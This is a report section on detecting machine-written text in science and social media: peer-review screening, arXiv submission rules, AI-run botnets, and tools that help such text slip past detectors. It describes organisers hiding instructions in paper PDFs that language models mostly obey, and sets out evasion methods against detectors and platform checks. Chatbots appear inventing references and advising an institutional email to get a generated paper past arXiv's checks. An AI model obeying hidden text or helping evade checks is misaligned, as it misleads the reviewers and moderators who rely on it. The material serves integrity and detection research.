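An honest paper may resemble a mill's product because a mill copied its abstract, or because its author imitated a mill's paper without knowing what it was. BERT's output doesn't show which sentence looked like a template, so an editor cannot decide whether that sentence is just the normal way to report a gene study. The training labels are also uncertain, because the mill tag depends on how Retraction Watch staff read each publisher's notice.

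### Peer reviews

Journals and conferences also have to judge the reviews they receive. In November 2025 the computer scientist Graham Neubig received long reviews of his work for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were full of bullet points and asked for unusual analyses. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the conference's reviews for AI text. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that Pangram's chief executive replied the next day and that the company screened 75,800 reviews.

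Pangram marked 15,899 of the ICLR reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. It marked none of the reviews for ICLR 2022, which were written before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. The 2022 reviews are a good control because they belong to the same formulaic genre and were written for the same conference. Although Pangram sells the detector, this result makes it unlikely that false positives account for much of the 21%.

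The figure still does not measure how many reviewers neglected their job. Pangram could mark a report as AI-generated even if the reviewer had read the paper closely, written rough notes and had a model turn them into the report. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Undisclosed use broke its rules, but the detector cannot determine what a reviewer did before the model wrote the report.

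#### Hidden instructions

ICML 2026 avoided judging style by offering two policies, one that banned language models and one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the phrases would usually appear in the review. Most of the models they tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

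The list allows about 14 billion different pairs, too many for anyone to guess the right one. A reviewer might still write both phrases by chance if they were ordinary enough. If a person had a one in 1,000 chance of using each phrase, independently, both would appear in about one review in a million, and ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews. The organisers also read every flagged review, in case a reviewer had found the instruction and was only quoting it.

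ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people. It removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer was one of the 506, about 2% of all submissions. For 51 people, more than half of their reviews contained the phrases, so ICML deleted all their reviews and dropped them from the reviewer pool.

This is direct evidence that text from a model reached the review, and it needs no estimate of how often honest people write like machines. It also shows a breach of the rule, since these reviewers had agreed not to use a model at all. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. However, the penalty also affected people the evidence did not implicate, because a rejected paper usually has co-authors who had no part in the review.

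The method misses anyone who rewrites the chatbot's answer or notices the instruction, so the 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, are a minimum. They can't be compared with Pangram's 21%, which comes from a conference where reviewers could use models.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, began hiding instructions in papers in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. Sören Auer, a reviewer who converts PDFs into Word documents, saw the hidden text and initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted it to win favourable reviews. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) also quotes a reviewer who found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers. If NeurIPS used one set of phrases for many papers, its evidence is weaker than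 ICML's, especially with phrases as ordinary as "The claims of the paper", which a reviewer could easily write unaided.

### After a flag

Many journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which generally advises editors to put a concern to the authors first, and to contact their employer if the answer is unsatisfactory. In January 2025 the journal *Heliyon* retracted a paper on solar power. Its publisher, Elsevier, had compared two versions and found that citations to one author's own work had risen from none to ten. It had also asked the authors to explain some passages that were hard to understand, and they could not. Neither check required a judgement about who or what had written the paper. The co-author told Retraction Watch that the extra citations had gone in without his approval, so even a sound finding may not apply equally to everyone named on a paper.

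How a wrongly suspected author can respond depends on the signal. Someone whose output looks impossibly high can show what they contributed to each paper, or get a database to split a profile that merges several people. Someone suspected of copying a template can supply the code, the reason for choosing certain years and the results for other factors. If the wording raised suspicion, drafts and notes are more useful than a score from another detector. Authors who used a model only to correct their English are better off saying so early, even where the rules do not require it, because that explanation looks much weaker after an accusation.

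If the journal retracts anyway, it may record the author's disagreement, but as with the surgery review, readers may not learn the reasons. An author who has exhausted a COPE member's complaints procedure can take the case to COPE, which looks at whether the journal followed proper procedure and does not decide whether the paper is sound. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to keep the names of people it finds in breach and share them with other conferences and journals that ask, so a mistaken finding could affect a reviewer for years.

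Three journals from one large publisher already run the cancer classifier on submissions. They do not tell authors about a flag, so that mills cannot learn which wording to change. Scancar and colleagues say that staff make every final decision with the help of other tools, and that the journals reject a paper only after finding serious integrity problems. This protects honest authors from rejection on the flag alone, but they may still face a slower or more hostile reading, and they cannot offer the raw data that would clear up a flag they don't know about.

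## How do preprint servers screen a flood of submissions?

Preprint servers exist to share research quickly, so their staff and volunteers check only that a paper looks like real research in the right field, and leave readers to judge whether the results are correct. A journal, by contrast, can ask an author for raw data before it decides whether to publish. On arXiv, the largest preprint server, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees look at each paper before release. An author can now produce a paper in minutes, but the moderators' work per paper has not fallen by as much.

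arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. In 2023 the figure was about 14. arXiv also had 205 moderators in 2023, which works out at about 85 submissions a month each. The same 205 people would have had nearly 200 each in September 2026.

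闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while submissions to other categories roughly doubled overall. Some of the growth comes from more research on AI, and the totals don't show how much comes from chatbot-written papers.

### Counting common words

Machine-made papers are older than chatbots. SCIgen generates random computer science papers by filling slots in stock sentences with technical terms. By 2014, two large publishers, Springer and IEEE, had withdrawn more than 120 SCIgen papers. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, reported in *Automated screening* (2014) that the server's software could spot such fakes. They used common words, such as "the" and "of", at different rates from papers that people wrote.

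Common words make a good test because they appear hundreds of times in papers on any topic. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the words in human papers and 4% in a generator's output. A 5,000-word paper should then contain about 300 of them if a person wrote it and 200 if the generator did. If each word were an independent draw, the human count would have a standard deviation of about 17, so 200 would be six standard deviations too low. Counts vary more than this among real authors, but a screen can combine the evidence from dozens of common words.

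Such a screen can flag text that doesn't read like the rest of its field, which could include a clumsy translation or an outsider's sincere essay. It cannot detect invented data in ordinary prose. Language models learn their word rates from human writing, so they easily avoid SCIgen's mistake. They still leave much fainter traces, such as the extra uses of "these" in biomedical abstracts.

Ginsparg has gone back to the idea. Singh (2025), who interviewed him, describes prototype screens based on patterns of common words, text density, slide-like bullet points and traces of machine translation. Ginsparg intends them only to pick out papers for a closer look, because a non-native speaker who used a model to tidy up their English could also trigger them.

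### Higher output and polished prose

Moderators used to rely on a quick skim, which Ginsparg calls "the one look approximation to peer review". A paper usually passed if its author seemed to know the field's literature and methods. Ginsparg told Singh that skimming no longer works with text from language models, because the abstract and even single paragraphs look reasonable, and only someone who follows the argument notices the gaps. He suspected that good prose might now be a sign of poor work.

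Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, including Ginsparg, tested this suspicion in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

Kusumegi and colleagues first had to work out who used a language model. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. If a later abstract's words resembled the rewritten set closely enough, they counted it as model-assisted. They classed an author as an "adopter" from the first such abstract onward. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar authors who had not adopted a model. They left out core AI fields, where output was growing quickly anyway.

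| Server | Rise in output, all adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36% | 38% | 24% |
| bioRxiv | 53% | 89% | 40% |
| SSRN | 60% | 89% | 46% |

Names and employers were a rough proxy for whether an author was a native English speaker. At the average gain, an author who used to post two papers a year on arXiv would post about 2.7.

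Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not prove the models caused the rise. People who already planned to write more may have been keener to try a chatbot. The way the study dated adoption could also inflate the gain. An author who always uses a model for one abstract in ten has a 10% chance of producing at least one model-assisted abstract in a year with one paper, and a 47% chance in a year with six. The detector will therefore tend to date adoption to a busy period, and the months that follow may look productive for reasons unrelated to the model. Other errors make the gain look smaller. For example, people who heavily edit a chatbot's text escape detection and end up in the comparison group.

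Even taken at face value, gains of 36% to 60% per author would not double submissions. But the data end in June 2024, and later models may have had larger effects. Ginsparg also told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, whom a study comparing authors' output before and after adoption would mostly miss.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the prose was by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word has a Flesch score of 34. Text with 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores 7, so it counts as much more complex.

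More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 among papers with no sign of language model use, but with a worse chance among model-assisted papers. Publication is a crude measure of quality here because some of these papers had only a few months to get published. But review scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 followed the same pattern.

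Among model-assisted papers, those with more complex prose did worse, but this doesn't mean that model-assisted papers were worse overall. One possible reason is that the model wrote most of the text in the papers with complex prose and only corrected the plainer ones.

Moderators see papers written with and without a language model in the same queue. Suppose 30% of papers in plain prose are good whether or not a model helped, while 40% of papers in complex prose are good without a model's help and only 20% with it. If half the papers in each style are model-assisted, 30% of each are good, and complexity doesn't help a moderator judge quality. But models tend to write complex prose, so more than half of the complex papers may well be model-assisted, and complexity would then be a bad sign. Holding it against a careful author who has always written long sentences would be unfair.

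Submission volume has also become less useful for screening. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators would restrict people who submitted well above it. With AI tools, nobody knows where that limit is.

### Review papers and newcomers

Since late 2025 arXiv has introduced several rules that don't require moderators to guess who wrote a paper. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section stopped posting review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described many submissions as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the technology news site 404 Media. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules and said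 other sections might follow.

Review articles are the easiest kind of paper to mass-produce because a model can write one without any experiment or new proof. But arXiv's rule also delays careful surveys written by people, which must now wait for peer review before they can appear there. The rule shifts the work of reading from arXiv's moderators to journal and conference reviewers, who also face a flood of submissions.

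arXiv next changed its rules for newcomers, who until January 2026 could usually submit without further checks if they had an email address from a university or research institute. Ginsparg's son had shown him how little protection this gave by asking a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes, it had produced a professional-looking paper and recommended using an institutional email address to submit it to arXiv.

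Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mainly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). In mathematics, people with an institutional address can still get an automatic endorsement if they have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page.

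Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but they don't have to check that it is correct. They vouch that a real member of the field stands behind the work, which addresses responsibility more directly than any test of style. The rule is hardest on people without contacts, who have to write to strangers. Endorsement carries a risk similar to one Kusumegi and colleagues had warned about. They said that as prose became a poorer guide to quality, reviewers and editors might rely on an author's institution and reputation instead, which would undo some of what outsiders gain from language models.

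Submissions kept rising and passed 30,000 in a month for the first time in March. That total does not show how many papers the rule kept out.

### The one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples were references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to change a summary or a note to fill in the real numbers.

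arXiv uses an algorithm to pick out suspect papers, and readers can complain about papers it has already posted, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator then has to document the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and the author can appeal. The Next Web (2026) suggests that arXiv can enforce the rule without an AI-detection system. That is true of the evidence, which anyone can read, though arXiv still uses software to help find it.

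Reports differ on what happens after the year. Dietterich wrote that later submissions must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent. But in July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement and that only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work. He said the condition typically ends after three such papers, which could still take three more years for somebody who writes one paper a year.

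arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. When the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted it, though arXiv may suspend that person as well.

The ban applies when a paper contains proof that nobody checked its text, so an author could lose access for a year over a single paper with invented references. Posting volume and writing style are not grounds for it. An author could post 20 papers a year in bland chatbot prose without breaking this rule, as long as none contained such proof.

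Invented references are strong evidence of chatbot use. The Next Web cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. If causes other than chatbots have not become more common since 2023, they can account for at most a tenth of the recent cases. A moderator would still have to rule out innocent explanations, since an author may have copied a faulty reference from someone else's paper, and a paper about chatbots may quote a chatbot's remarks on purpose.

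The main doubt is whether arXiv can enforce the ban. A study that Ginsparg co-authored found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that this implies thousands of offending arXiv papers a year, each needing a decision and perhaps an appeal. At an hour each, 5,000 cases would take about three people a full year. If arXiv pursued only a few, Richardson argues, authors would have little reason to check their references. Anna Abalkina, another specialist, welcomed the ban because it gives arXiv a way to enforce its rules and mainly affects paper mills.

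Sigurðsson also says that tools for finding suspect papers take a lot of work to test and install, and soon stop being useful because models improve and users adapt.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped every submitter at two new papers per calendar month, in all subjects. Moderators could already restrict individuals at their discretion, and since 2024 each submitter had been limited to three submissions under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the new limit because they also take up moderators' time. In a summary of the terms, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that papers submitted by a co-author do not count. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

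Dietterich defends the cap by arguing that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Like Amazon's limit on new books, the cap makes these authors wait without anyone accusing them of using a model.

arXiv nevertheless received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, and a little above the average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. But the total is a poor test of the cap, which leaves most authors alone. Suppose that 800 people had each been sending five papers a month, out of 40,000 submissions in all. The cap would remove 2,400 papers, or 6%, and two months of ordinary growth would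 replace them. If those were the papers that took moderators longest, though, the cap would save more time than the total suggests. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how long papers now wait and how many arXiv rejects.

The cap applies to whoever uploads a paper, so people who co-author many papers may barely notice it. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. The cap affects people who work alone more. Someone who submitted 1.5 papers a month before using a model would just exceed it if their output rose by the 36% that Kusumegi and colleagues measured on arXiv.

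Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objects that arXiv has limited how much science it accepts to what its volunteers have time to screen. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from question to result in days, and that their work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. This is a good argument against a permanent cap. In the short run, however, moderators cannot screen papers as fast as authors can now write them, and without a cap an honest author with one paper has to wait behind everyone else's submissions.

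### Other servers

bioRxiv and its sister server medRxiv, for medical research, have staff and volunteer scientists look over manuscripts for plagiarism, for material that isn't research and for content that could endanger health. medRxiv also asks for details such as ethics approval and, for clinical trials, a registration number. Anyone who has run a real study has these to hand, and an editor can check them, whereas a person with only a chatbot's paper would have to make them up. PsyArXiv, for psychology, relies on volunteer moderators, and SSRN, which the publisher Elsevier owns, checks submissions without peer review. All of these checks concern a single manuscript, whereas arXiv's cap counts papers across a submitter's whole month.

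Smaller servers have had the same problem. The engineering server engrXiv (2025) posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 the year before. Its staff attribute the rise partly to the server becoming better known and partly to AI-generated spam, which by mid-2025 had become coherent enough to pass a casual glance.

SocArXiv, for the social sciences, accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, while its rejection rate also rose sharply. It responded by narrowing its scope to social science and declaring a moratorium on technical AI research. Like arXiv's rule on review papers, these limits spare moderators from judging who wrote a text, but they also exclude some honest work. Authors whose AI papers SocArXiv turns away can still try arXiv, if someone there will endorse the paper.

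## How do adversaries avoid these signals?

arXiv can cap each submitter at two papers a month because newcomers need an endorsement before they can post, so a second identity is hard to get. On social platforms one person can open many accounts, and a limit on each account matters less. How well an adversary can hide there depends largely on what it costs to run many accounts.

### A few busy accounts or many quiet ones

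A campaign that fakes public support needs a large number of posts. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, about the 2017 British general election, points out that these can come only from a few accounts posting a lot or from many accounts posting a little, which is much more expensive. It therefore made sense to start by looking for high posting rates.

The article sampled accounts that had mentioned the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, or the prime minister, Theresa May. Almost 7% of the accounts in Corbyn's sample averaged more than 50 tweets a day, and they produced over 19% of the mentions. In May's sample, over 10% of accounts tweeted that often, and they produced 22% of the mentions. More than three-quarters of these accounts' tweets were retweets, which require no writing.

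A campaign that wants 10,000 posts a day could use 20 accounts posting 500 each, ten times the Oxford limit, or 1,000 accounts posting ten each, which would stay below every published threshold. But each of the 1,000 would need a name, a photo and a plausible history, and if they all posted the same sentence, comparing their wording would expose them. Writing 10,000 different posts by hand at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 42 people.

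Language models remove most of the cost of writing posts, but not the cost of accounts. Sherwood News' *Elon Musk didn't rid Twitter of bots* gives 2024 prices of $7 a month for an X subscription and $20 for ChatGPT. Subscriptions would have cost $140 a month for 20 accounts and $7,000 for 1,000. Accounts can post without subscribing, but only subscribers could share in X's advertising revenue.

That revenue was small for accounts with few readers. Sherwood News mentions a human writer who earned about $130 a month from about 9 million views. At that rate, an account would have needed nearly 1.9 million views a month to pay for both subscriptions. Some operators of AI-run accounts bragged of making hundreds of dollars a month, but nobody outside X could check how many did.

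AI agents reduce the work of running each account, because an agent can browse, choose a post to answer, and write and publish the reply. They also often post at irregular times, so they can pass timing tests even if the operator makes no effort to hide the automation.

### The network that posted its error messages

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They called the network fox8, after one of the websites it promoted. Some of the accounts had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals, which often contained the phrase "as an AI language model".

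The phrase alone was weak evidence of automation. Yang and Menczer found it in tweets from 9,112 accounts and checked 100 of those accounts by hand. Of these, 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. The researchers identified the network by looking for accounts that linked to any of three suspicious news websites.

Neither volume nor wording would have exposed these accounts. They had posted about 150 tweets each on average, which an account posting at the Oxford limit would reach in three days. Botometer identified almost none of them as bots. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which almost certainly came from a chatbot.

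A detector that OpenAI offered at the time did better on a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans. But when Yang and Menczer applied the best threshold from that test to 1,986 random accounts, the detector flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets such as "thank you" and "amen", which both scored above the threshold, caused many of the mistakes.

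Coordination was much more visible. The average fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people who had tweeted the same phrase. The operator could have hidden this by not having the accounts follow or reply to each other, but the accounts would then have lost the followers and replies that made them look popular.

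Yang and Menczer suspected that fox8 was only a small part of the problem and that other operators were more careful. Fox8's operator let error messages through, so its accounts are a poor guide to how well careful networks hide.

### Forty methods in six months

A spammer can also accept being caught and keep changing methods. Search Engine Journal quotes X's Nikita Bier as saying that one spammer had switched methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier put X's response time at 12 to 18 hours. If X was always that fast, the 40 methods worked for a total of 20 to 30 days.

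The spammer kept going, so this was presumably worth the effort. Bier's count also leaves out any method X never noticed, and the 12 to 18 hours may start when X noticed a method rather than when the spammer first used it.

Bier said nearly all spam on X is posted to make money. Most accounts in the July purge were posting about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from technology companies. Faster blocking can therefore drive out spammers by making their work unprofitable, but a government that wants to influence opinion can keep posting at a loss.

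### Quiet accounts that nobody read

In August 2026 X announced that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. According to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), X said that 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. These accounts wrote that AI strains the electricity grid and raises prices, and posted cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich at the public's expense.

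*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, some with AI-generated cartoons. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. The campaign may have been larger, since searching for a single hashtag could have missed other posts.

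An account that posts three times will not exceed a daily limit, and its few posts give timing tests and text detectors very little data. X suspended these accounts anyway, so it probably relied on other evidence, though it did not say what. Posting so little also kept the accounts from gaining any followers. Building an audience takes months of regular posting, which gives a platform much more to examine.

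### Machine text in disguise

Adversaries can also try to hide that a model wrote the text. A humanizer is software that rewrites machine text so that detectors will take it for human writing. *DAMAGE* tested detectors on AI-written student essays before and after humanizers had rewritten them. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small models rewrite their own output. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, ran an openly available humanizer on drafts that models had made by rewriting American government texts. Each study set its thresholds to flag a fixed share of human texts:

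| Test | Detector | False positive rate | Caught before rewriting | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAMAGE* | GPTZero | 5% | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| *DAMAGE* | Binoculars | 5% | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Perrone and Romano | Fast-DetectGPT | 1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| Perrone and Romano | Binoculars | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev | 5% | 72.8% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 5% | 7.6% | 20.1% |
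| Wang and colleagues | Binoculars | 5% | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Humanizers hid the essays much better than simple rewriting hid the models' own output. A model that rewrites its own text probably goes back to its usual wording, which humanizers try to avoid.

In the test by Wang and colleagues, Binoculars did little better than guessing, which would catch 5% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. The drafts in that test kept the content of human originals, which seems to make detection hard. Perrone and Romano found that Binoculars caught only 15% of human texts that a model had rewritten, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 31%. Both detectors are therefore weak against a plagiarist who has a model reword someone else's article, and they are equally unlikely to flag a draft that an honest author had a model polish.

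Rewriting can also make machine text easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both caught more of the government drafts after the humanizer had rewritten them. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found the same effect from light paraphrasing by a small model, and suggests that the paraphrasing model adds patterns of its own.

After heavier rewriting, every detector in the same study still scored a random machine text above a random human one at least 86% of the time on one of the study's two datasets. But the scores of many machine texts had moved close to the usual cut-off, so the detectors flagged fewer of them. Lowering the cut-off would catch more machine texts but also flag more human ones.

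*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports the largest drop in detection. It used a commercial humanizer on scientific abstracts that a model had written or rewritten. At the usual threshold, Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them. Before humanizing, Pangram had missed 13% to 19% and GPTZero 38% to 44%. The study used only one humanizer and did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning.

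#### Retrained detectors

Detectors can recover by training on humanized text. *DAMAGE* compares a version of its detector trained without any such text to one trained with a small amount of it. At the default threshold, the share of humanized essays caught rose from 73% to 97%, but the false positive rate on human essays also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%.

The retrained detector therefore catches more humanized essays, but each flag is weaker evidence. The earlier version was about 270 times as likely to flag a humanized essay as a human-written one, and the retrained version is only about 29 times as likely. If 2% of essays were humanized machine text and people wrote the rest, the share of correct flags would fall from 85% to 37%.

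Newer detectors may have avoided this trade-off. *IdeaLens* (2026) measured how much detection of machine text fell after humanizing or similar disguise, averaged over seven tests. The drop was 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4, 42.6 for EditLens-3B and 6.4 for the IdeaLens detector, which looks for ideas that came from a model because rewording leaves them in place. Pangram 4 also flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. Those pages cover a wider range of genres than the student essays, so the false positive rates for the two are not directly comparable.

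How useful a detector is against humanized text depends on the rule being enforced. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested humanized peer reviews. If a conference banned all use of language models, Pangram would flag 92.8% of the violations. If it allowed reviewers to polish their own writing with a model, Pangram would wrongly flag 65.6% of polished reviews that had gone through a humanizer. Reviewers who followed that rule would have little reason to use a humanizer, so the 65.6% figure may not describe many real cases.

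Russell and colleagues paid their expert readers for a list of the clues they used to spot machine-written text, then told a chatbot to avoid those clues. Many automatic detectors did considerably worse on the resulting articles, but the experts as a group still recognised them as machine-written.

#### What the disguise costs

Rewriting also damages the text. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial humanizers on 20 texts that contained numbers, names or quoted passages. The humanizers changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts, depending on the tool. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were only sample phrases. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. They used a program to find the changes, and roughly one in six of the changes it flagged may have been wrong.

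The earlier *DAMAGE* audit found that weaker humanizing tools added nonsense or invented citations. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick the more coherent version of a text, it chose the humanized one 26% of the time for the best tools and 3% for the worst.

A wrong number in a reply does little harm to a spammer who wants views, but an altered result or invented reference is much riskier in a scientific paper because readers can check it. On arXiv, an invented reference can lead to a one-year ban. A tool that hides signs of automation may therefore introduce errors that are stronger evidence of it.

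### Evidence that rewording leaves in place

Operators who make every post different still have to control the accounts and get them noticed. The fox8 accounts followed and replied to one another. The three websites they promoted shared a network address, and their owner had registered all three within two days.

Platforms can also see when an account signed up, and which devices and network addresses it uses. A thousand accounts on one phone would stand out, and buying a separate phone for each would be expensive. Households, libraries and offices also share devices and addresses, so sharing is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the accounts belong to a bot farm.

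Payments can also help identify who runs an account. In 2024 X began requiring people who shared in its advertising revenue to confirm their identity. The rule makes it harder for one person to collect money through many accounts, but it does not affect anyone who earns money elsewhere. Sherwood News reports that after the rule took effect, at least one account from a network that had advertised its AI-run accounts was still active and still had its paid check mark.

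Language model providers have their own records of how people use their models. According to Walker, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had disrupted two China-linked networks that used ChatGPT to write about tariffs and AI's energy use. An operator can avoid leaving records with a provider by running an openly available model on their own computers.

### Hard limits on Moltbook

A platform can apply a rate limit without any evidence about who is posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied how six changes to Moltbook's rules and instructions affected the behaviour of AI agents, usually by comparing the week before each change with the week after.

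On 8 February 2026 Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell 88%, from 33 to four. Moltbook had also advised agents to upvote helpful posts, but they mostly ignored this until upvoting became a step in the checklist they run. The share of comments with an upvote then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

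Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and advice does not, but the evidence that hard limits work is mixed. New agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day, more than the three allowed, so the limit on posts does not seem to have held. Their other actions fell to about 0.4 per agent, far below the 20 comments allowed, so something besides the limit was probably reducing comments.

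Other limits were less effective. A cap of 100 comments a day had no visible effect. When Moltbook began asking agents to solve a maths puzzle before their posts became public, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzle may not have caused these increases, because Moltbook relaxed its advice on following other agents at the same time. But language models can solve the puzzle, so it was unlikely to keep them out.

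The largest fall in posts, 48%, came after Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. This worked because the agents were running Moltbook's checklist. An adversary's agent would follow the adversary's instructions, so only limits that the platform's servers enforce would restrain it. Those limits apply to each account, and an adversary can get around them by opening more accounts, so they work best when new accounts are hard to get.

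### Who is left in the flagged group

As careful adversaries learn to avoid a rule, the people it flags change. Take again a platform with 98,000 humans and 2,000 automated accounts, and a rule that flags 3% of humans and 80% of automated accounts. Suppose careful operators run half of the automated accounts and adapt until the rule flags them no more often than humans. Later, some careless operators give up, and careful ones take their place:

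| Stage | Careless bots flagged | Careful bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adapted | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 2,940 | 35% |
| Careful operators adapt | 800 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 2,940 | 22% |
| Careful operators replace careless ones | 160 of 200 | 54 of 1,800 | 2,940 | 7% |

The platform has 2,000 automated accounts throughout, and the rule treats humans as before. But the number of flags falls from 4,540 to 3,154, which the platform could easily mistake for success. By the last stage, the 490 highly prolific humans flagged in the earlier example outnumber the flagged careless bots three to one.

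Text detectors can produce the same result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged most of the older abstracts that a model had lightly edited, but after humanizing it flagged fewer than 2% of the abstracts that a model had written or edited. An editor who investigated only flagged papers would find many authors who had used a model to improve their English and hardly any who had hidden their use of one.

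The problem can grow if a platform retrains its detector on the accounts it has caught, because those examples will come mostly from careless operators. To find out what it is missing, the platform would have to examine a random sample of accounts it has not flagged.

A rule that flags high posting volume may still restrain careful adversaries after it stops catching them. An operator who once posted 500 times a day from each account and now posts ten needs 50 times as many accounts to produce the same output. A count of flags doesn't measure this effect, so a platform that dropped the rule because it mostly flagged humans might see the high-volume accounts return.

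## How should people who write with AI be treated?

As careful operators learn to avoid volume rules and detectors, a growing share of the people caught are authors who used a model to improve their own prose. Editors and moderators need a policy for these authors. The options are to forbid machine-written text, require authors to disclose it, hold the named author responsible whatever tool they used, ask only for proof that a person is present, or cap everyone's output. Many institutions combine two or three.

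### Forbidding machine text

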